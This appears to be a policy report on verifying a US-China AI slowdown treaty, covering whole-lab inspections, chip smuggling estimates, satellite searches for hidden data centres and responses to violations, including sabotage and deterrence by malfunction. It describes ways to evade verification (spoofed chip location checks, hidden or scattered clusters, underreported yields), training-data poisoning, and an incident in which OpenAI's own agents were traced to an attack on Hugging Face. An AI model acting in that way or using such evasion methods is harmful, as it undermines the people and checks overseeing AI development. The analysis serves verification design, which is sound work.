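Engineers are testing some parts of the design. The draft reports that the company Amodo Design is investigating whether taps can reliably split the light signals in very fast data-centre cables. The company has also begun experiments on clearing a machine's memory in a way that others can verify. The researchers Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that uses measurements such as power and temperature to tell training from other work. According to the draft, the full design is not ready for laboratory tests by people trying to defeat it.

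### Questioning the staff

Staff interviews need no new hardware. Inspectors could ask engineers which runs they worked on, ask technicians whether anyone had moved chips, and compare the answers with the logs. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A false declaration about a project of that size might require many people to tell the same lie. Baker and colleagues also propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to stop someone from reporting a violation.

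The value of interviews is uncertain because a government could limit knowledge of a violation to a small, loyal group, and AI systems that take over engineering work will reduce the number of people who need to know. Harack and colleagues do not think an agreement should depend mainly on personnel.

### Reaching a verdict

A failed test does not necessarily mean that the owner cheated. A chip may have malfunctioned, or someone may have recorded the wrong software version. If each honest segment has a 1 percent chance of failing for an innocent reason, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 checks is 45 percent. A treaty that treated any failure as proof of cheating would therefore often accuse honest countries. Readers of the working draft pointed out that frequent false alarms could also lead inspectors to ignore a real violation.

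The inspectors would therefore need an agreed procedure for doubtful results. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific problem, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. These steps have to happen quickly because, as Daley points out, discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model still informs other states but comes too late to warn them.

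### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers. In principle, any one layer could be enough to answer all four of their questions, with the others as backup.

| Layer | How it would check a declared run | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Flaws are hard to repair, and rivals may distrust the maker | Features exist but are probably not secure enough |
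| Network taps | Auditors compare traffic with the declaration | The best positions require redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated computation | Auditors repeat samples and account for the remaining chip time | Measurement error, unsolved technical problems | Needs development and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Ready |
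| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages contradict the declaration | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Already in use for other treaties |

The six layers are not fully independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on people inside the project revealing something. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 78 percent chance. But if the same small, loyal team could defeat all three, the chance would stay close to 40 percent. A technical layer adds more protection because it can work when nobody talks. Tampering with a technical layer would probably require more accomplices, so the layers that rely on staff can help expose it.

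### Whether inspections must wait for new hardware

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most methods for verifying AI agreements needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test the most promising exception, a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, in less than two years. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, still lists secure chips and trusted computing infrastructure as targets for research. Harack and colleagues classify rules about data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect that governments can get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

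These estimates mostly assume that governments will insist on keeping their secrets. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers commentary from August 2026, drops that assumption. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could walk through the offices and data centres, question employees, and read the companies' messages, code and computing logs, but they could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

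In the test case, an inspector could see who had started the 15,000-chip run, read its code and ask the engineers what it was for. Such access would also allow more detailed rules, such as limits on AI systems that do AI research without supervision. AI Frontiers argues that this needs no new invention because companies already keep detailed records of employees' work and chip use.

Those records don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem in time. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and foreign inspectors reading the same logs might not have been faster. A training run that uses thousands of chips for months would be much easier to notice than the behaviour of some agents, so the incident raises more doubt about detailed rules for AI agents than about a rule that large runs must be declared.

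The two sides are closer than they appear, and their important disagreement is over whether governments would let the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart also wrote that physical access can often replace missing technology, and AI Frontiers expresses hope that governments would use the years gained by a slowdown to develop better tools. AI Frontiers reports that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support developing such tools, a request that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

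### How much secrecy whole-lab inspection would cost

AI Frontiers claims that inspecting whole labs would reveal little that rivals cannot already get. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack into networks. The claim is partly true, because one well-placed employee may be able to describe an important discovery from memory.

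Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and spying can provide reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. If they could, the two governments would not need inspectors to check the agreement. A spy can steal a valuable secret by succeeding once, but verification requires nearly complete coverage. Inspecting the whole lab would provide that coverage, but would also reveal failed experiments, unreleased models and future plans that a spy might miss. It would expose any military or intelligence work in the same building too, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. That would be difficult if the military ran the AI project.

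The country in the lead would also lose more from inspections. President Trump has already cited the American lead as a reason not to open American AI to China, so he is unlikely to see admitting Chinese inspectors as a small change.

Inspectors would learn about security weaknesses as well as inventions. AI Frontiers suggests that if either country ended the inspections, the other could slow that country's AI development with cyberattacks on its training runs. Each government would know, before admitting inspectors, that months of reading its code and network records would make such attacks easier to plan.

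The commentary compares its proposal to the way American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles. Those inspectors could count the covered warheads without learning how they worked, but whole-lab inspectors would read the designs.

A slowdown would make stolen methods less valuable for a while, since neither country could freely use them to train better models, but their value would return if the agreement ended. So AI Frontiers is probably right that human inspectors could verify a great deal without new hardware, but probably wrong that they would expose few secrets. Governments might accept that exposure after a disaster, which is roughly when AI Frontiers expects them to act. Before then, each government could test whether outsiders can follow what a frontier laboratory is doing by sending its own inspectors into domestic companies, which would give nothing to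 a foreign rival.

### Why better monitoring may not make agreement easier

Daley describes a feedback loop that could defeat more modest inspections too. Suppose the Americans ask for hourly power readings from the Chinese site. Chinese officials fear that the readings will reveal when the laboratory starts major experiments and how quickly China could mobilise its computing power, so they offer monthly totals. These leave more doubt about what the chips were doing. American opponents of the agreement use the doubt to argue that nobody can verify it, and demand hourly readings and more visits. The Chinese officials become more worried about spying and restrict access further.

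Better monitoring technology could make China offer less data. An AI system might detect a violation in the monthly totals that human analysts would miss, but it might also combine those totals with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out the laboratory's plans. China would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from data that the Americans had stored.

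Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sealed audit room and the neutral data centre are attempts to do this. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but the research did not test a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Filterability also could not limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

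The loop is not inevitable. The American and Soviet governments settled their dispute over the scanner at Votkinsk within months, although they only had to agree on how to measure a missile. Daley expects some leakage and some doubt to remain under any AI agreement.

Daley recommends that government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists test the tools together before negotiating positions harden. They would measure how quickly each tool detects a violation and how much else it reveals. They would also publish what remains uncertain, so that opponents would find it harder to invent new technical objections whenever an agreement came close. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that and proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises or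 unofficial ones.

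## Chip export controls and the search for hidden computing

Joint tests of that kind would cover sites that both governments already know about. A government that wanted to cheat would more likely use chips its rivals had lost track of. The best evidence on how easily chips go missing comes from the American attempt to keep advanced ones out of China.

### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections to other chips, and sold it in China without a licence. The Commerce Department stopped those sales in October 2023 by dropping the condition about connection speed. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*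 (2026), before Commerce required a licence for that chip too in April 2025.

President Trump lifted the H20 restriction three months later, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 set the conditions, including a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. The November 2026 rule against remote access to advanced chips tightened controls again.

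In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop smuggling through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

These reversals make the controls a poor guide to what a steady limit would achieve, but the controls show how quickly a company can design a product that barely satisfies a technical definition. A treaty that counted only chips above a certain speed would let Chinese and American manufacturers do the same.

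### How many chips got through

Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. His industry sources said that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. The timing suggests that many Chinese buyers had been content with the H800 while they could buy it legally.

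The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of the number of smuggled AI chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The report put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers used reports from six news outlets. They also found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

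The researchers used this evidence to model two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, a real cloud company outside China orders thousands of chips and diverts some of them. The researchers did not know how many such companies there were or how many chips each one moved, so they repeatedly drew those numbers at random from plausible ranges and reported the spread of the totals.

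Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. On the export side, it added up every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for possibly false claims, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each probably sold in a year.

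The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators and journalists discover. Suppose the true allegations add up to 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total is then about 190,000 if 80 percent of all smuggling is discovered, 600,000 if 25 percent is, and 1.5 million if 10 percent is. Epoch AI took 25 percent as its central value, partly because authorities detect roughly that share of tax evasion. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, so the median is not a reliable estimate.

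| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (17,000–770,000) | Not covered | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), for 2024 only |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. All three also rely on much the same news reports.

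By the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's. China's total would therefore be less than a tenth of the world's. Many chips got past the controls, but the controls probably still left China with far less computing power than it would have bought in an open market. These estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries.

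### Three cases and a discrepancy

The largest American prosecution concerns employees of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors accused them of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates the quantity at about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors also say the accused used thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges, so officials were suspicious before the public was. But servers worth $510 million had allegedly gone to China in April and May 2025 alone, ten months before the indictment.

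In a smaller case, the owner of the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling that had begun a year earlier. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. Investigators traced more than $50 million that he had received from China.

In February 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 about who would use servers worth $390 million. According to Epoch AI's figures, those servers held about 15,600 H100s.

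In each case the authorities brought charges months or years after the first shipments. They can punish the smugglers, but they have no power to retrieve chips already in China.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how chip accounting works in practice, although nobody has proved wrongdoing. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Subtracting one figure from the other, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium, leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They could be in China, in a warehouse or on their way to another data centre.

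Inspections by the manufacturer have not stopped chip smuggling. A single inspection proves only that the chips were there that day. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI counts those chips among the ones smuggled to China.

The government has also spent little on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported deals, while the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls had $55 million a year to enforce them.

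### Checking where a chip is

CNAS recommends location verification for chips. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and cannot be in China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

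The method has two weaknesses. A smuggler could extract the secret key from a chip in Shanghai and put it on a computer in Singapore that responds in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would need better protection against tampering. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, in which case investigators would know it was missing but not where it had gone. That would still help, because they could trace the serial number to the company that exported it. Under the present system, they may not learn that a chip is missing for a year.

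In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that customers could use to check the location of their chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. Another Senate bill, from April 2025, would pay people who report smuggling. CNAS argues that the Commerce Department could already require location checks as a condition of export licences.

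American proposals for location checks on chips alarmed the Chinese government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had hidden tracking or shutdown features, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. For a treaty to use location checks, both governments would have to trust the same system, so they would have to design it together. Otherwise, they would have to rely on inspectors to count the chips by hand.

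### Why a treaty would be a different test

China never agreed to the American limit on chip exports. Selling the banned chips is legal there, so dealers advertise them online and talk to reporters. The American government can only pressure sellers, most of whom are outside China, and has no right to inspect Chinese data centres.

A treaty would require Chinese police and customs officers to enforce the limit too. A Chinese company that used smuggled chips at a declared site would risk inspectors finding them. Private smuggling would probably be much harder than it is now, so the chip leaks of 2024 and 2025 make that part of the problem look worse than it would be under a treaty.

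Cheating by the government could be worse than these smuggling cases. The smugglers used shell companies and false labels, but a state has intelligence officers, diplomatic cargo and chip factories. It could also shut down the online dealers before it started cheating, which would deprive foreign analysts of the evidence behind half of Epoch AI's estimate.

### Looking for the building

A government that has acquired undeclared chips has to put them somewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible a data centre is at different sizes.

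| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of its size | Some factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

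Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their main evidence is a test of a computer program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

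Chips are also becoming more efficient, so a site can hide more computing without drawing more power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, in three years a 10-megawatt building that looks the same from outside will hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s.

A government that wants to hide a computing site can choose a place where large machinery is normal. It could put the chips in a mine and disguise the digging as ordinary work, or run them from its own generators to keep their power use out of grid records. Reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more than 100 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that placing 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would be technically feasible under demanding conditions.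 Underwater microphones might detect the machinery, but heat sensors would be of little use except in shallow or calm water. No single type of sensor would be enough to rule out such a site, though satellites would have a good chance of detecting its construction, especially if analysts also had the suppliers' records.

The simplest place to hide computing may be a data centre that inspectors already visit, where extra power and cooling would attract little attention. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. This precaution is worth the trouble because Iraq put part of its secret nuclear programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were checking.

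Purchases offer another way to find a site, since the companies that supply its switches, pumps and chillers could report unusual orders.

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend searching for hidden buildings but relying mainly on tracking chips, because such buildings are hard to find, the agreement limits the chips themselves, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion for another reason. As the permitted amount of computing falls, the building needed to break the limit gets smaller and harder to see, but one chip is as easy to track by serial number as 10,000 are.

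By one count, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore record new chips as they are made and track them to declared sites. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China. They think further work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This seems too reassuring, because a chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI, which was looking only for the largest data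 centres, has located sites holding 15 percent of the total. A government-directed company could move its own chips to a secret site without any change of owner.

Suppose that an agreement covers 10 million H100-equivalents and the inspectors' count is accurate to 1 percent. Up to 100,000 could be missing without anyone being able to prove it, enough to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. False reports of worn-out chips could easily create a gap of that size. If owners report scrapping 3 percent of the stock in a year, 300,000 chips are removed from the inventory, and a government that secretly kept a third of them in working order would have 100,000 undeclared chips. To prevent this, inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips destroyed.

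A 1 percent error in the count would also leave several times as many chips hidden in the United States as in China, because the United States has several times as many. Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably demand a more accurate count of American chips than American negotiators need of Chinese chips.

### Chinese factories and scattered training

Chip tracking depends on access to every factory that makes AI chips, and China has its own factories. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 that year. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to use more Chinese chips, so controls that slow China down now could leave more chips outside American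 control later.

American inspectors would have to work inside SMIC's factories, where the company could still deceive them by underreporting how many chips work. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 silicon wafers a year with 60 chips on each, or 1.2 million chips. If 45 percent work and the factory reports 40 percent, it can hide 60,000 good chips. The false report would be plausible because manufacturers have trouble predicting how many chips will work. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and count both the good chips and the rejects.

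Most plans for chip tracking rely on TSMC in Taiwan, but even TSMC has made mistakes. CNAS notes that American officials were investigating the company's part in making chips that ended up with Huawei.

Distributed training, which splits a training run between distant data centres, makes searching for buildings even less useful. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. A government with 100,000 hidden chips could divide them into 20 such groups, each too small for satellites to detect reliably.

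Scattering the chips also gives investigators more sites to find. If each of the 20 sites has an independent 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that someone finds at least one is 88 percent. If the chance per site is only 3 percent, the chance of finding at least one is 46 percent. Investigators could then trace the other sites through the first one's suppliers and network connections. Baker and colleagues add that a very scattered project would need many accomplices.

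Distributed training weakens chip tracking much less than it weakens the search for large data centers, because inspectors can discover that a chip is missing without knowing where it is. But they could no longer ignore small sites, and would have to track chips into thousands of ordinary companies and universities.

### Combining weak signs

Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips by combining all these methods with mandatory reporting, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Suppose that sales records, satellite images, power use, equipment purchases and informants each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden site in a year. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, so the chance of detection is 83 percent.

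That is a yearly figure, and a training run may take less than a year. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of detection is 76 percent during a 289-day run on 10,000 chips, but only 13 percent during a 29-day run on 100,000 chips. In practice, the government would first have to collect the chips and build the site, which would give others more time to notice.

The five methods are unlikely to be independent. A military base with its own power station, its own suppliers and staff who live on site might evade all of them. If there is a 50 percent chance that it does, the yearly chance of detection falls from 83 to 42 percent, and the chance of detection over three years is only 50 percent.

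False alarms limit how sensitive the system can be. Suppose a country has one hidden site and 10,000 innocent buildings that resemble it, and each method has a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly flagging any given innocent building. The next table uses the independent version of the example and shows what happens if inspectors wait for more than one sign before requesting a visit.

| Signs needed before a visit | Chance of visiting the hidden site in a year | Innocent buildings visited in a year |
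|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | About 490 |
| Two | 47% | About 10 |
| Three | 16% | Usually none |

No government is likely to accept 490 surprise visits a year, most of them to factories and hospitals. Waiting for two signs before visiting a site would reduce that to ten, fewer than the 18 a year that New START allowed, but inspectors would then be more likely to miss the hidden site in any one year than to find it. In practice, both signs would also tend to appear together at innocent sites, since a factory that needs heavy cooling tends to use a lot of power as well.

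### How long a covert project could last

There is more published work on how many chips a government could hide than on how long it could hide them. The best-known estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports that the group expects the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The forecasters calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage by training a military AI on the other 1.5 percent of its computing.

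That decade is only the time the hidden project would need to succeed, not an estimate of when anyone would discover it. It also depends on the 98.5 percent figure. Epoch AI's figures put China's total at roughly two million H100-equivalents, so the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. Yet the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone spans more than a million. The forecasters assume that both governments cooperate, open their sales records and declare what they have, which would narrow that range a great deal but might not narrow it to 30,000.

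Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such a plan is not free of trust, because each side must rely on the other's first declaration of its chips. He is right that this is the weakest point. Samples soon showed that North Korea's first plutonium declaration was false, but a chip carries no chemical trace of how many others came off the same production line.

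The weapons programmes that governments hid outside declared sites went undetected for about three to 18 years. AI projects may not stay secret for as long, since commercial satellites now photograph the whole world. But in three years, 10,000 hidden chips could complete three successive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers could apply what they learned from each run to the next.

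## What happens after a violation is found

A government that hides an AI project also has to consider what will happen if others find it. In his 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the violation than they will lose if it is discovered. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, developed the argument in a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

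*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé's own answers were mostly gloomy. He expected world opinion to achieve little because people forget quickly. He thought the injured country might not want to spoil larger plans over a violation it could no longer prevent. He also thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would probably fail unless combined with a military response.

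### How much a violator has to lose

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − p)G and an expected loss of pL. The loss is larger when

p > G/(G + L).

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain from success | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|
| One ninth | 90% |
| One third | 75% |
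| Equal | 50% |
| Three times | 25% |
| Nine times | 10% |

In the earlier example of a hidden site with 100,000 chips, five independent methods together had a 13 percent chance of exposing a 29-day run. To deter that run, the violator's loss if caught would have to be nearly seven times its gain if not caught. Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the violator expects, so a detection method deters nobody if it is kept secret.

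The formula assumes that a violator who is caught gains nothing from the violation. This is reasonable for a half-built radar, but a government that has already trained a model and hidden copies can keep the benefit even after it is penalized. For example, let the gain be 10 and the penalty 5. If others always discover cheating before the run ends, a 67 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If half of the discoveries come too late, even certain discovery barely deters cheating, because the violator loses 5 half the time and gains 5 the other half.

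Iklé distinguished between military responses that restore the situation that existed before the agreement and those that go further and punish the violator. If the other countries only restore the old balance, L is close to zero and the violator has little reason not to cheat. He described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured countries would have to show they were ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race than if they had never signed.

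### Inspections and sanctions

The mildest response is to demand more access. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, starting with measures such as extra inspections or suspended market access. More inspections make sense when the evidence is doubtful, because an innocent government can accept them more easily than a punishment. But Iraq accepted intrusive inspections after losing a war, and Iran accepted them in return for relief from sanctions. A nuclear-armed government that refused inspections would be much harder to compel.

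Sanctions have sometimes helped. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said they played an important part in the 1994 agreement. But sanctions are slow. The UN first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in 2006, nine years before the agreement that limited the programme, whereas a large AI training run can finish in a month.

Governments that want to enforce the limits also need a coalition. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. A secret superintelligence project might threaten everyone, so more governments would have a reason to act, provided they believed the accusation. The United States damaged its credibility in 1998, when it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to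 convince critics that the plant had made weapons.

Sanctions against China or the United States would be expensive for everyone else. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, some foreign car makers had to stop production within weeks. Either country could also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council.

Governments may decide to live with a violation instead. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines the cases of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which Versailles forbade. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent as large as Britain's, which also breached Versailles. The radar case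 was the only one of the four in which the violator backed down without a war.

### Chip cut-offs and matching the violation

Cutting off a violator's chip supply is more targeted than a general trade embargo. But the violator would keep the chips it already has, so the cutoff would do little to stop a training run in progress. It would matter more if the violator's project needed several years and several generations of chips. It would also hurt China more than the United States, which designs most AI chips and has close relations with Taiwan. China would have to respond to a US violation in some other way, such as by limiting rare earth exports.

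The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a faster version. If inspectors cannot establish what a declared group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Any doubt then counts against the owner rather than the rival. The commentary also suggests hardware locks that disable chips unless several countries regularly approve their use. If one country broke the agreement, the others could stop renewing its approvals. This is probably the best peaceful answer to a fast breakout, but it requires each government to accept that a rival could disable its data centres in a crisis. It would also miss undeclared chips, unless the manufacturer had fitted them with locks that the violator could not remove.

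Matching the violation is easier to threaten because a government can do it alone. The United States began work on a medium-range missile after Russia deployed the 9M729. In AI, matching would mean resuming the training the agreement was meant to stop. A government that signed because it feared losing control of superintelligence would be increasing that danger to punish someone else. It might also be too far behind for the threat to matter. Matching is most useful while the violation is small and the two sides have similar AI capabilities.

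### Sabotage and force

Around 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Press reports attributed the attack to the United States and Israel. The attack delayed enrichment without starting a war, but Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more.

Bombing can destroy known facilities, but it tends to end the cooperation that lets outsiders find unknown ones. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put more effort into a secret enrichment programme. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it was obstructing UN inspectors. The inspectors, who had left just before the attack, did not return for almost four years. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

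None of these countries had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. A nuclear arsenal does not prevent every attack. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas a government at peace would have to risk nuclear war over evidence about what some computers were calculating, and its leaders might reasonably doubt that evidence.

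An attack on an AI project could also come too late. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the violator may have stored the model's weights elsewhere. Sabotage during training is therefore more useful than sabotage afterwards. AI Frontiers mentions poisoning the training data to insert hidden flaws and using Stuxnet-style attacks on the chips. If these worked slowly and secretly, the violator might spend months training a flawed model before noticing.

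### What the draft treaty would allow

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that suspects another of cheating first notifies that government and the Executive Council, which the United States and China control. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the council then agrees to a challenge inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

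Even if the council decided immediately, inspectors might not enter until six days after the complaint. That would be soon enough to interrupt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes about 23 days, but the same chips could finish a run at the draft's legal ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six hours.

Once the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Since the United States and China each have a veto, either could block a finding against itself.

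The draft gets around this veto by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit any attack to stopping the project, publish its reasons and targets, and say what would make it end the attack. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country that has left the treaty remains a legitimate target.

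The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto the verdict on their own attacks, so they would still be judging their own conduct. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe if the missiles land in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe a training run as an armed attack.

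Scher and colleagues answer that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, so it is better for the treaty to specify when and how they may do so. This makes sense for a third country that defied both the United States and China, because the two could act together without either fearing the other's response. It helps much less when one of them is the violator.

### The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

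*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper argues that a country that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other country, and one that lost control of it could destroy them all. Rivals would therefore act early, and because large AI projects are easy to disrupt, any attempt to win the race would invite sabotage. Governments that understood this would hold back.

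The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A rival would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider damage a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. To keep the competition stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other, build data centres away from cities, distinguish ordinary uses of AI from dangerous projects, and eventually allow inspections.

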